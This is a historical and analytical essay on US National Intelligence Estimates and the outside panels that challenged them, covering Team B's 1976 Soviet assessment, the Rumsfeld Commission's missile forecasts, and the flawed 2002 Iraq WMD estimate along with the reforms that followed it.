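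This reasoning is mistaken because American intelligence was at least as likely to find no working system if the program had failed as if it had succeeded. A failed program leaves nothing to find, while a successful one might be detected. Finding nothing therefore can't raise the odds of success, though the heavy spending was some evidence that the Soviet navy might eventually succeed.

### Testing the claims

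The later evidence in the table comes from Garthoff, who compared the panel's claims with what the Soviet Union did. He had worked on the official estimates and plainly disliked the Team B exercise. But he drew much of his evidence on Soviet strategic forces from an internal CIA evaluation of 1989, which was critical of the CIA as well.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | CIA or NIE | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
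| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984, with the ability to reach America | CIA: mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | 235, deployed mainly for such targets |
| Finding American missile submarines | Success possible, and perhaps already under way | Little potential within ten years | The threat did not appear |
| ICBM accuracy | Better than the NIEs had allowed | Too low in the early 1970s, too high from 1977 to 1980 | Below both Team B's and the later NIE figures |
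| Military spending | No restraint from the civilian economy | Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, until a revision in 1982 | Growth of about 2 percent a year from 1976 |
| Mobile missiles | SS-20s, which could reach Europe and Asia, might quickly become ICBMs | The related SS-16 ICBM program would stay small | No SS-16 deployed and no SS-20 converted |

The CIA was right about the Backfire bomber, but the intelligence agencies as a group were less accurate. Most of them gave it an unrefuelled radius of about 2,800 miles, while a newer CIA study put it between 1,850 and 2,100 nautical miles. Team B thought this made little practical difference, because every Backfire that American intelligence had seen carried a probe for refuelling in the air, and the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber although it had a shorter reach. The panel acknowledged that the Soviet Union had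 no sizable tanker fleet, that the crews flew fairly short missions, and that the bombers' bases faced Europe and Asia. Those facts were better evidence of how Soviet commanders meant to use the Backfire than Team B's points, which showed what it could do in principle.

Both the CIA and Team B made mistakes about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would land. Against a missile silo, halving that radius is worth about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so small errors in the estimate had large consequences. The CIA had underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, as Team B charged, but it then overestimated it. The 1973 NIE predicted a serious threat to America's Minuteman missile silos by 1982, and by 1978 the predicted date was 1980 or 1981. In the mid-1980s, after the CIA had corrected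 its figures, the estimators postponed the date to the early 1990s. Garthoff attributes the overestimate of the late 1970s to better-than-expected tests of two Soviet missile types, not to Team B's arguments.

Vulnerable silos would not have left the United States helpless, because it also had submarines and bombers. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if Soviet forces could in theory have carried out a first strike, Moscow probably could not have gained anything politically from it.

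The panel's strongest evidence concerned military spending. In 1976 the CIA had recently raised its estimate of the Soviet military budget to roughly double the old figure, partly because of a source who had seen the figures for 1970. The CIA's estimates had been seriously wrong for at least ten years, but the agencies had corrected the error before the panel reported. The count of missiles and tanks had not changed, so the higher figure meant mainly that each had cost more to build than analysts had thought. That could reflect a strained economy as easily as unlimited ambition.

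Pipes and his colleagues concluded that competition from the civilian economy had not constrained Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to in the foreseeable future. But the growth of military spending had just slowed, and weapons purchases stayed almost flat. The CIA also missed this, reporting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year until 1982, when its analysts found that the real rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent. Over six years, a budget growing at 2 percent a year increases by about 13 percent, compared with about 30 percent at 4.5 percent a year.

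The panel's record on civil defence is more mixed. It noticed that the summaries of the estimates had ignored Soviet shelters and evacuation plans for years, and the 1976 NIE acknowledged that the program was larger than previously thought. But the panel also wrote that there was no reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would reach its goal of keeping losses in a nuclear war acceptable, which the panel put at fewer than 10 million casualties. CIA studies later estimated about 85 million immediate deaths if an attack came with little preparation, and 15 million even if the authorities had evacuated the cities and filled the shelters.

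Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. This is fair to its forecasts but a little harsh on its criticisms of earlier estimates. For example, Garthoff himself blames mirror-imaging for the low forecasts of Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia, and says that critics of mirror-imaging missed this instance. But Pipes's panel did notice it, devoting a paper to these forces and describing the reasoning behind their separate treatment as "unabashed mirror-imaging". The panel differed from Garthoff on the forces' purpose, which it thought was to dominate Europe and he considers largely defensive.

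The panel's main mistake was to assume that intelligence estimates still ran low, as they had in the 1960s. The exercise was designed to find more underestimates, but the estimates of the late 1970s and early 1980s generally ran high. Every annual NIE on strategic forces from 1974 to 1986 overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the bottom of the estimated range for Soviet warheads was above the true number.

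No one can score the panel's central claim, about Soviet intentions, in the same way. Garthoff concedes that the debate over what Soviet leaders believed may never be settled, though he knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could survive and win a nuclear war. Ten years after the panel's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was offering arms cuts. That counts against the panel's description of Soviet purposes as unchanging, though it does not prove that Leonid Brezhnev had modest aims in 1976. The State Department's dissent in the 1976 NIE holds up better. Its analysts doubted that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning position as a practical goal in the foreseeable future.

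### The Senate review

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. Its staff had studied the original documents and the record of estimates since 1959 and interviewed people from both teams. The committee accepted that outside experts should review the NIEs, but it concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. No one had supervised the panel closely, and it had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one.

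The committee criticised the official side too. It found the 1976 NIE's discussion of Soviet objectives too short to be useful, and thought both teams focused too much on weapons. It recommended that outside reviews continue, with more varied members and closer supervision, but Pulcini writes that the Senate study prevented any repetition of the exercise.

The committee declined to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that this made no sense, because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. He was right in principle, but nobody in 1978 could know how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have in 1984 or how much their spending would grow. The committee could have scored the old forecasts of missile numbers, and the panel would have done well on those. But limiting the review to procedure had an advantage, because people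 who disagreed about the Soviet Union could still agree that a panel with one outlook was a poor test.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave the best defence of that choice, arguing that competitive analysis is supposed to sharpen disagreement and force a committee to face the difficulties in its position. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Pipes later answered his critics in "Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth" (*Commentary*, 1986). He and his colleagues had already admitted in the 1976 report how the organisers chose them, but insisted that they had tried to weigh the evidence objectively.

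Moynihan's argument is unpersuasive because the other side already had a hawkish voice. The Air Force had been dissenting along the same lines since 1960, and in the 1974 NIE all three military services wrote that the Soviet Union foresaw a decisive shift of the strategic balance in its favour. The estimates therefore already contained the panel's main contention, though more briefly. The panel added a longer argument and the prestige of its members.

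Hart was much harsher, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He cited letters that he thought showed board members cared more about changing the estimate's conclusions than improving its quality. The historians Anne Hessing Cahn and John Prados later made a similar case, and Cahn's 1998 book is titled *Killing Détente: The Right Attacks the CIA*. The selection of members supports their case. But people can sincerely believe that an estimate is wrong and also want a different policy, and the record of the 1960s gave the board a real reason for concern.

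### Did the estimates change?

A CIA list, *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, dates the panel's report to 1 December 1976 and that year's NIE on strategic forces to 21 December. A few days later, *The New York Times* described the contest, and the idea spread that the outsiders had completely reversed the official view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected this claim.

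The 1976 estimate was somewhat more pessimistic than the 1974 one, which had doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly decided to seek superiority. The 1976 estimate said those leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom to pursue their foreign policy. The military services added a stronger dissent, describing a programmed effort to reach a dominant position in the world. Garthoff thinks the panel encouraged the services and made some of the CIA's statements more cautious, but he considers the overall effect small. Later estimates did move towards the panel's position on particular weapons, but he attributes this to new evidence.

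The shift had also started before the panel met. The 1975 NIE raised the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority, and Team B quoted the passage and called the admission gratifying. The advisory board's earlier complaints may have helped to produce it, in which case the influence came from the people who commissioned the panel rather than from the panel itself. The change did not last. By March 1980 the main text of the NIE, much of it written by the new Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence.

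Some admirers still credit the panel with much more. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a selection of extracts published in 2025 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, opens by asserting that the panel changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The editors cut the sentence in which the panel explained that the organisers had chosen members for their sombre views, and put an ellipsis in its place.

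There is better evidence that Team B affected what analysts studied. In January 1977 the agencies issued a short, unusual estimate on Soviet strategic objectives, which set out three competing views without choosing between them. A declassified memo in the CIA's files cited interest in the Team A and Team B results as a reason to study Soviet objectives in depth, probably with the help of outside scholars. According to Pulcini, the agencies also considered a new method that would cover Soviet "grand strategy" and make more use of speeches and doctrine.

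She argues more broadly that Team B was part of a reform of the estimates that began in the 1960s. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted Congress to pay for a missile defence system, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird announced that a Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried or would soon carry several separately aimed warheads. The estimators disagreed and stood by their judgment under pressure, though they softened other passages and printed more dissents. They turned out to be right about the missile. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then a White House budget official, recommended more competition in interpreting intelligence. Two years later Colby abolished the office that wrote the NIEs and divided its work among individual officers, hoping to make more room for disagreement and to meet policymakers' demands.

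Officials had been promoting the idea of competing views for at least five years before Team B, so it is hard to credit the panel with it. The panel met so little resistance after Colby left because the office best able to defend the estimates no longer existed. President Carter continued the reorganisation. He abolished the advisory board in 1977, and Turner created the National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates. The Senate committee had recommended a collegial group of this sort, but it was criticising Colby's system of separate officers as much as Team B.

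### Did policy change?

The panel had more effect outside the government, largely because of leaks. Its conclusions leaked to the press several times despite orders from Bush and the board's chairman, and the Senate committee could not find out who leaked them. Readers learned that a group of experts with access to secret files had found the threat much worse than the CIA had, but they could not read the panel's reasoning about submarines or its admission that it had worked hastily.

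Many of the people who promoted the panel's view belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that began campaigning against détente in November 1976. Nitze and Pipes were both members. The overlap makes it hard to separate the panel's influence from theirs, because they held these opinions before they saw the files and would have argued for them anyway. The exercise let them claim they had checked their opinions against the government's own evidence.

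By 1978, Moynihan wrote, the idea that the Soviet Union intended to overtake the United States had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in official Washington. He cited remarks by Carter's Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, who was puzzled that the Soviet Union was pushing so hard. But Brown was responding to a Soviet build-up that the official estimates also described, so his remarks do not show that he got the idea from Team B.

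The case that Team B affected SALT II is similar. Carter and Brezhnev signed the arms treaty in June 1979. Nitze became one of its leading opponents, and the campaign against it weakened its support in the Senate. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. Without the invasion the treaty might still have failed, but no one can show that Team B would have been the reason.

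Cahn and Prados made the boldest claim about spending in a 1993 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where they called Team B "the trillion dollar experiment" and linked it to Ronald Reagan's military build-up in the 1980s. Reagan did share the panel's picture of a growing Soviet advantage, and he gave posts to several members of the Committee on the Present Danger. But Carter had already begun to raise defence spending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan's officials could also justify the build-up with the CIA's own figures, which until 1982 overstated the growth of Soviet military budgets. Garthoff writes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject when the CIA corrected those figures.

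Reagan's Director of Central Intelligence, William Casey, had served on the advisory board and belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger. The new administration did not dispute the official estimates. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff and asked what the CIA had done with his panel's report in the four years since he delivered it. Garthoff describes the inquiry as Pipes's personal interest, which the administration did not pursue.

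## How did the Rumsfeld Commission change the official missile estimate?

After the Cold War, American estimators had to judge whether a smaller hostile country, such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq, would build an ICBM. Congress was arguing about whether to pay for a national missile defence. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and Space Command, which both had a stake in that argument, asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), or NIE 95-19, opened by flatly predicting that within fifteen years no country apart from the declared nuclear powers would have a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada.

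Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a platform that included missile defence. The Defend America Act called for a national system by the end of 2003. President Clinton and the Act's opponents in Congress cited the estimate as a reason to wait, as the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* complained. Some members of Congress alleged that the analysts had skewed their judgment to suit the administration.

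Congress's auditors at GAO examined the estimate, NIE 95-19, first. In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), they objected that its main judgment implied 100 percent certainty, although it listed substantial uncertainties and intelligence gaps. The analysts had also presented assumptions as findings, including that no country would sell an ICBM and that a new one would need about five years of flight tests. The auditors could not ask them why, because the Director of Central Intelligence refused access to the National Intelligence Council. But they found the estimate consistent with two from 1993, which had said more about unlikely and unwelcome outcomes.

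### The Gates panel

Congress had also ordered a review by outsiders. The Director of Central Intelligence, John Deutch, asked one of his predecessors, Robert Gates, to lead it. The other six members included Henry Rowen, who had worked on RAND's bomber-basing study. In the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), the public version of their review, the panel unanimously reported no evidence of politicisation but called the estimate "politically naive". Senior managers had not warned the analysts how much it would matter to politicians, the original drafter had left, and the final version was rushed.

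The panel thought the evidence for the main conclusion was stronger than the analysts had made it seem. China had needed more than twenty years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than fifteen to develop a satellite launcher, and both had far more resources than North Korea. The panel agreed that a country like North Korea was unlikely to build and test its own ICBM before 2010, even with foreign parts and engineers.

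The panel was much harder on the analysis. It called leaving Alaska and Hawaii out of the headline finding "foolish from every possible perspective". The analysts had barely considered why a government might want a long-range missile, which matters because a crude weapon of terror needs much less accuracy than one meant to hit a military base. They had dismissed ICBMs because they thought hostile countries could not build them, and ship-launched cruise missiles because they thought those countries would not want to use them. The panel wanted a standing "red team" of inventive technical people to look for ways a missile threat could emerge before 2010.

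### Who sat on the Rumsfeld Commission

*Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann, 2003) presents the Rumsfeld Commission as a Republican response to the Gates panel's disappointing review. The dates do not quite fit that account, because the law creating the commission passed in September 1996, three months before the Gates panel reported. Greg Thielmann also had a stake in the argument, because he had directed the State Department intelligence office that covered missile proliferation.

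Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of the nine commissioners and Democratic leaders nominated three. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, chaired the commission. It was not one-sided, since its members included both Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, and the physicist Richard Garwin, who had spent decades explaining how an attacker could defeat missile defences. Garwin (1998), in *What we did*, recalled that Rumsfeld ran the work fairly and made every commissioner agree to every word. Members could file dissenting footnotes, preferably with a second member's support, but nobody did.

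The commission also had a stronger legal basis than a team that officials assemble for one exercise. According to the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), the law called on the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence to cooperate fully and promptly, and gave the members six months from their first meeting to report. The members received hundreds of briefings and saw highly restricted files. They also published an unclassified summary, so critics could assess their reasoning directly instead of relying on leaks.

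The law limited the commissioners to ballistic missiles and did not call for recommendations on how to respond to the threat. This kept them from arguing openly for a missile defence, which Garwin opposed, but it also meant they never compared missiles with other ways of attacking the United States. Garwin thought a hostile country could bring a nuclear weapon into a harbour by ship at far less cost, which anyone deciding whether to spend billions on interceptors would need to know.

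In its report of 15 July 1998, the commission concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. The members' differing politics make their agreement more impressive than that of a hand-picked team, but the wording also made it easier to agree. Someone who expected a North Korean ICBM soon and someone who thought North Korea would never try to build one could both accept that it was able to do so in five years.

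### One missile, two questions

NIE 95-19 mainly addressed what was likely to happen by 2010. The commission asked whether a determined government could get what it needed for a missile program from the open market, the black market or spies, and give Washington as little warning as possible. The choice of question greatly affected the assessment of North Korea's Taepo Dong-2, a two-stage missile that had not yet flown.

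The NIE analysts gave the North Korean missile a range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, enough to reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. They thought it could be operational between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest, and that a longer-range missile was unlikely by 2010. Deep in the text, they added that North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres as early as 2010 if its program was more aggressive than they thought likely and moved faster than they thought possible. Such a missile could reach the contiguous United States, a possibility the estimate's opening judgment ruled out.

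The commissioners wrote that once the Taepo Dong-2 was ready, North Korea could test it within six months of deciding to and deploy it soon afterwards. Lighter versions might fly 10,000 kilometres and reach as far as a line from Phoenix, Arizona, to Madison, Wisconsin, but they would take longer to develop and would probably need another flight test.

Some of this disagreement was about definitions. The commission counted all fifty states, so it treated a missile that could hit Alaska as a threat to the United States, but such a missile did not affect the NIE's headline. Payload also mattered, and the NIE analysts had not stated what weight they assumed the Taepo Dong-2 would carry. GAO noted an intelligence judgment that another country could increase a missile's range by 90 percent by cutting its payload by 70 percent. An increase from 6,000 to 10,000 kilometres is 67 percent, so a lighter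 warhead might explain most of the difference. But a missile limited to a lighter warhead would be less dangerous, because an early nuclear weapon would probably be too heavy for it.

The two reports disagreed about how much warning to expect before a long-range missile was deployed. The NIE analysts expected to detect a program many years ahead. They called foreign assistance a "wild card", while the Rumsfeld Commission called it a fact. The commission's best evidence was the No Dong, a medium-range missile that North Korea had deployed after a single known flight test, although American analysts had expected a regular series of tests first. Garwin considered the differences between the reports "more apparent than real", which seems right about what North Korea was capable of but not about warning.

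Warning time mattered because the Clinton administration planned to develop a missile defence by 2000 and then remain able to deploy it within three years. If North Korea needed five years to build an ICBM and Washington noticed after three, the missile would be ready in two years and the defence in three. A planner can use this calculation without believing that North Korea will probably build the missile, which is the best argument for asking what North Korea could build. Deciding how much to spend on closing the gap still requires some idea of how likely the missile is.

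### The launch and the new estimate

Officials at first gave the commission a polite but limited welcome. On the day of the report, Tenet (1998), who had succeeded Deutch as Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to members of Congress that the two sides differed more about when threats would appear than about whether they would. On 24 August General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that he and the other chiefs still trusted the intelligence agencies to provide the necessary warning.

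A week later, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 over Japan in an attempt to put a satellite into orbit. NIE 95-19 had anticipated a test of this smaller missile; one group of analysts expected it at any time and another around 1997. But the rocket had a third stage that American intelligence did not know about until it flew. The third stage failed, and the flight did not test whether a warhead could survive re-entry. The launch was therefore good evidence that North Korea could surprise American analysts, but only weak evidence that it would soon have an ICBM. The launch still made the commission look prescient because it came six weeks after the report.

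The next full estimate clearly shows the commission's influence. The National Intelligence Council's analysts wrote in its public summary, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), that they had taken the commission's recommendations into account. They now reported what each country "could" do as well as what it was likely to do. For example, North Korea could turn the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM with a light payload, but was more likely to arm the Taepo Dong-2. The analysts also began to date a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which they said moved the projected dates a few years earlier. The commission had measured progress towards a first flight before North Korea's launch, so the launch cannot have been the source of that idea, though it probably made it easier to accept.

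Some of the change was already under way. In his letter, Tenet mentioned red-team studies of shortcuts to an ICBM, much as the Gates panel had recommended. But he also said recent contact with the commission had prompted a review of how his analysts described uncertainty and alternative scenarios.

Some analysts objected in the 1999 summary itself that the new format's prominent "could" statements gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. Thielmann makes the same complaint about the treatment of Iraq, which began with what Baghdad could test in a few years and only later said that analysts disagreed about whether any test was likely by 2015. He is right about the emphasis, but the 1999 text still gave readers more useful information than the single sentence stated with certainty in 1995.

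### How much did the commission change policy?

Senate votes help separate the commission's effect from the effects of the launch and of existing support for missile defence. Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 770* (1996) shows that 53 senators voted in June 1996 to bring the Defend America Act to a decision, short of the 60 they needed. A later bill, which would have made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as technologically possible, got 59 votes in May 1998, two months before the commission reported. It got 59 again on 9 September, after both the report and the launch, with the same four Democrats in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *NMD Bill Stalled in Senate; New Bill Introduced in House* (1998). Senator Strom Thurmond said at a U.S. Senate (1998) hearing fifteen days later that the commission had "fundamentally changed the debate", although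 it had not yet changed any votes on that bill.

On the day the commission reported, Defense Secretary Cohen called funding for missile defence adequate (*Statement by Defense Secretary William S. Cohen on the Rumsfeld Report*, 1998). In January 1999 he added $6.6 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion through 2005, and said he expected the threat to justify deployment soon. He cited the commission first and then the launch, according to the announcement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Missile Defence Plans & The ABM Treaty* (1999). When a reporter asked what had changed, a White House official gave the same two reasons and added that the budget was due for 2000, the year in which the administration would decide about deployment under a schedule set in 1996 (White House, *Press Briefing by Robert Bell*, 1999).

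In March 1999 the Senate passed the National Missile Defense Act by 97 votes to 3, after its supporters accepted amendments that left funding to the annual budget process and reaffirmed the goal of negotiating cuts in Russian nuclear forces. Clinton had dropped his veto threat by then, and CBS News' *Senate Approves Missile Defense* attributed the Democrats' turnabout to North Korean missile tests and Chinese weapons espionage. Clinton signed the act in July but insisted that he had not decided to deploy anything, and in 2000 he postponed the decision.

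The commission probably affected the official estimate more than it affected the law. Missile defence was one vote short in the Senate before the commission reported, and most of the senators who later switched to supporting it did so after the launch, the administration's shift and the amendments. But the report gave them a respectable reason to switch, and Cohen's announcement is fairly good evidence that it helped change the administration's position. Deployment came under President George W. Bush, after the attacks of September 2001 and with Rumsfeld as his defence secretary.

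### Were the forecasts right?

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1995 NIE: no new missile threat to the 48 states by 2010 | No hostile newcomer had such a missile by then |
| 1995 NIE: Taepo Dong-2 operational in 2000 to 2005 at the earliest | Its first flight, in 2006, failed |
| Commission, 1998: Iran might test its medium-range Shahab-3 at any time | Iran tested it a week later |
| Commission, 1998: a North Korean ICBM within about five years of a decision | First ICBM test in July 2017 |
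| 1999 NIE: North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong-2 that year | First test in 2006 |
| 1999 NIE: an ICBM threat from North Korea most likely by 2015, and from Iran probably | A North Korean satellite launch in 2012, but no ICBM test by either country |

The main conclusion of the 1995 estimate was right, but that does not justify its certainty. A forecaster who gives rare events no chance will often be right, but will be badly wrong when one happens. The estimate was supposedly complacent, yet its date for the Taepo Dong-2 was too early.

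The commission's main claim is harder to judge because it counted time from a decision that outsiders might not see. The commissioners gave Iran five years from when its leaders decided to build a missile, and left open whether they had already decided. If no missile appears, a defender can say that the government never decided to build one. Garwin added that the country would also have to give its program high priority, fund it fully and make good use of foreign help. The claim would be disproved only if a country met all these conditions and still failed to build the missile in time.

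The commission came closest to a testable claim when it wrote that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles that could directly threaten American territory. If North Korea had decided to build such a missile by 1998, the commission's five-year estimate meant it would have one by about 2003, but it took nineteen years. Thielmann concluded in 2003 that the commission must have been wrong about either the intentions of such countries or how quickly they could develop missiles. Diplomacy may have delayed the North Korean missile, since North Korea promised in 1999 to stop long-range flight tests. But that pause ended in 2006, eleven years before the first ICBM test.

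North Korea eventually developed an ICBM much as the commission had described. It first successfully flew a new intermediate-range missile in May 2017, tested an ICBM seven weeks later, and by November had tested one that could probably reach the whole United States. Many analysts think the engines derived from a Soviet design. The Gates panel had expected a flight-test program lasting several years. The commission's forecast was much too early, but it had a better idea than the panel of how short the final stage of development would be.

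Iran's record gives the warnings less support. It put a small satellite into orbit in 2009, but in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency still did not count it as having an ICBM. The agency judged that Iran could build a militarily usable one by 2035 if it decided to. The commission's report had made the same kind of claim 27 years earlier, with a shorter timeline.

The "likely" judgments in the 1999 estimate are easier to check than the "could" judgments because they can be converted to probabilities and scored. Analysts disagreed about when Iran would first test an ICBM that could threaten the United States. One group thought a test very likely before 2015, another gave it a better than even chance, and a third gave it less than an even chance. Iran had tested no such missile by then, so the third group came closest. If "very likely" meant 90 percent and "less than even" meant 40 percent,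 a standard scoring rule, the square of the error, would give the first group a penalty of 0.81 and the third 0.16. One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but a few dozen scored this way would be much stronger evidence.

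## How are National Intelligence Estimates protected from error and pressure?

Outsiders helped improve the missile estimates of the 1990s, but the intelligence agencies also have their own safeguards, most of which are part of the process for writing a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The October 2002 NIE on Iraq went through nearly all of these steps and was still badly wrong, so it is a good test of what they can do.

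### How the agencies write an estimate

The Director of National Intelligence authorises each request for an NIE, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A national intelligence officer, the senior specialist on the subject at the National Intelligence Council (NIC), then writes terms of reference that set the key questions, drafting responsibilities and publication date. The officer sends these terms to all the agencies for comment, so people who did not ask for the estimate can object to its question. According to an older CIA paper on the integrity of estimates, officials also broadened the questions beyond what policymakers had suggested, which is a direct check on scoping bias. A contractor has less room to broaden the questions because the contract defines what it must deliver.

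Policymakers take no part in drafting the estimate or in coordination, where the agencies negotiate its text. Agencies have a right to record dissents, but the National Security Act requires alternative views only when the Director considers them appropriate (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Outside experts take part only occasionally before the agency heads and the Director approve the estimate.

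Comments on the terms of reference can expose a slanted question, and coordination between agencies can expose a mistake if at least one of them can see it. An outside reader is most likely to notice a mistake that every agency has made, but outside review is the step agencies most often skip. Kent (1975), in a secret account of the process, also listed checks made after publication, including post-mortems on gaps in the intelligence and studies of whether estimates were valid.

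### The estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, Democratic senators on the intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Bush administration had not requested one. The responsible officer received the request on 12 September, and the agencies' representatives met to coordinate the draft on 25 September. The agency heads approved it on 1 October, although an NIE usually takes months. Congress finished voting to authorise the war on 11 October.

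The analysts wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The judgment on biological weapons depended largely on one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for making biological agents. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed about a hundred reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but they refused to let the Americans interview him. The one American official who had met him before the war came away with doubts. In 2011 Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up. Coordination between the agencies was a poor defence against this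 error because they were all reading the same man's reports, so their agreement provided almost no further evidence that his claims were true.

The agencies did disagree about the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, up to 60,000 of them. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, correctly argued that the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled for an efficient centrifuge but matched a rocket that Iraq already made. The CIA also paid a contractor to spin sample tubes at high speed, without involving the Energy Department. An analyst later told the Senate committee that the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". A test commissioned for that purpose is close to advocacy, even if every measurement is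 accurate.

The estimate recorded the dispute. The Energy Department held that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear program, though it accepted on other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding one. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed about the tubes but found the evidence of a rebuilt program inadequate as well. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that remark was deep in the text. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary.

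The public received even less information. A white paper released on 4 October mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made estimates read like facts.

The NIC did not send the draft to outside experts. One of its officials later told the Senate committee that they would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. But that same month David Albright, a physicist who had taken part in weapons inspections in Iraq, was publicly questioning the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges.

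Haste explains only part of the failure. Curveball's reports began arriving in 2000 and the argument about the tubes began in 2001, so the agencies had had plenty of time to check both.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Analysts had presumed Iraq had active weapons programs. They read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and missing evidence as a sign of concealment, much as Team B had done with Soviet anti-submarine research.

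The committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in the earlier ones. If a conclusion requires three independent judgments to be true, and each is 80 percent likely, the conclusion is only about 51 percent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

President Bush appointed a second inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former Democratic senator Charles Robb. In March 2005 it concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

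Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on these weapons. This is useful evidence that nobody ordered the result, but weaker evidence that pressure played no part, because analysts would have had to admit a serious professional failing to report that they had given in. Several Democrats on the Senate committee thought its report did not fully explain the intense pressure analysts were under, and the commission wrote that the analysts' environment did not encourage scepticism. Bush, who set up the commission, also did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers, including those in his own administration, had used the intelligence.

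### The Pentagon's rival assessment

While the agencies were working on Iraq's weapons, a Pentagon policy office under Douglas Feith produced its own assessment of Iraq's links with al-Qaida. The agencies had found contacts between the two but little sign of cooperation. Feith's staff described a "mature, symbiotic relationship". In August and September 2002, they briefed their conclusions to Rumsfeld, to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, and to White House officials. They showed the White House, but not Tenet, a slide on "fundamental problems" with how the agencies were assessing the information.

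In February 2007 the Defense Department's acting Inspector General found the work of Feith's staff lawful and authorised but "inappropriate", because they had produced intelligence assessments without clearly showing senior officials where these differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith answered that his staff had been criticising intelligence, as policymakers should, not producing it.

Feith had a point about the right to criticise the agencies, since they were about to be badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. But his staff showed the slide only when the head of the CIA was absent, though it was the part of the briefing the agencies most needed to answer. Team B, for all its faults, had at least had to argue with the official analysts in person. The agencies' more cautious view of Iraq's contacts with al-Qaeda also held up better than Feith's. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the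 contacts had ever developed into a collaborative operational relationship.

### The reforms after Iraq

Congress responded to the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required the Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", as quoted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. It also required a process for alternative analysis, sometimes called red-team analysis, in which someone deliberately tests a different explanation, and it gave analysts a person they could go to with concerns about bias.

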